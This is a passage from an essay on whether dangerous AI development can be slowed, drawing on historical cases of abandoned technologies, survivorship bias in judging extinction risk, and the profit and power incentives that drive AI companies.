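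Grace also points out that developers have no economic incentive to build a superintelligence that would probably destroy them, though they might do so by mistake. This is reason for hope only if they recognise the danger.

A handful of good examples is enough to support the modest conclusion that a slowdown is worth attempting, but not to show that one is likely.

Critics can object that many of the abandoned technologies promised little. Maas lists nuclear-powered aircraft, French hovertrains and half a billion copper needles that the US military wanted to put into orbit for radio communication. Some of these would have been expensive or soon obsolete. He also says that electric cars declined in the early 20th century because buyers found petrol cars more masculine, but the poor batteries of the time are a far more likely reason. Maas responds that people too easily decide in hindsight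 that an abandoned technology could never have worked. He finds that in a few cases treaties, public opinion or concern about risks led states to stop, but accepts that in others they thought the technology wouldn't work or would cost too much.

The AI Impacts cases avoid part of this problem because the technologies were potentially worth an enormous amount. But most of the benefits would have gone to the public. Pfizer would have earned little extra by finishing its vaccine two months earlier, because demand wasn't changing that quickly. AI Impacts doesn't know whether the temptation in these cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, and calls this the biggest reason to doubt that they show strong resistance to temptation. An AI company can charge its customers directly, so it captures more of the value it creates.

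### What survivors can't see

People can study only histories in which humanity survived. If a technology had a 50% chance of killing everyone, historians could write about it afterward only if humanity survived, and they might conclude that people handle such risks well. Because of this *survivorship bias*, humanity's survival so far is weak evidence that the risk of extinction was low.

The bias is much smaller for disasters that leave witnesses. Even a full nuclear war would probably leave survivors to record it, so about 80 years without one is evidence about the level of risk. The chance of going that long without a nuclear war would be 9% if the risk were 3% a year and 92% if it were 0.1% a year, which makes the record about ten times as likely under the lower figure. If a nuclear war would have killed everyone, anyone alive today would see 80 years without one at either level of risk,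 and philosophers disagree about how much they could learn from that.

Near-accidents help with this problem because people survive to study them whether the underlying risk is high or low. The bomb in North Carolina and the false alarm of 1983 suggest that the danger was greater than 80 years without nuclear war would imply. Similarly, an AI company that has released ten models without a disaster has about as much evidence of safety as NASA's managers had, and it could learn more from cases where a model nearly caused serious harm.

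Records also leave out much of what people did short of causing extinction. The Soviet weapons programme became widely known only after scientists defected and described it, and other secret programmes may never have come to light. Governments may also have quietly rejected dangerous ideas without leaving a record. The known cases are therefore not enough to calculate how often people hold back.

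### Profit as well as power

The atomic bomb gave states power but earned them no money, and no country expected to dominate the world by building more nuclear power stations, which did earn money. AI offers both money and power, so investors and generals can both push to develop it.

Maas identifies three features that seem to have helped states give up a technology on their own: a long, uncertain development with nothing profitable to sell along the way, a single institution in charge, and public dislike. He finds all three weaker or absent in AI. Developers sell each model and can use the money to build the next, and if one company stops, several others can continue. Public dislike may be growing, though, at least in the United States, where most adults think AI is developing too quickly.

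Because developers depend on sales, governments could also slow development by limiting them. Until about 1970, each doubling of nuclear power capacity reduced the cost of building more by a constant fraction. Then regulation and protests cut the number of new plants, so engineers learned less and nuclear power stayed expensive. Limiting sales of AI models could similarly deprive developers of money and of the experience they gain from customers. But AI Impacts is very uncertain how much this would hold back dangerous systems, since developers may be able to improve them with little deployment. A company with enough money could stop selling its best model and keep using it to build the next one.
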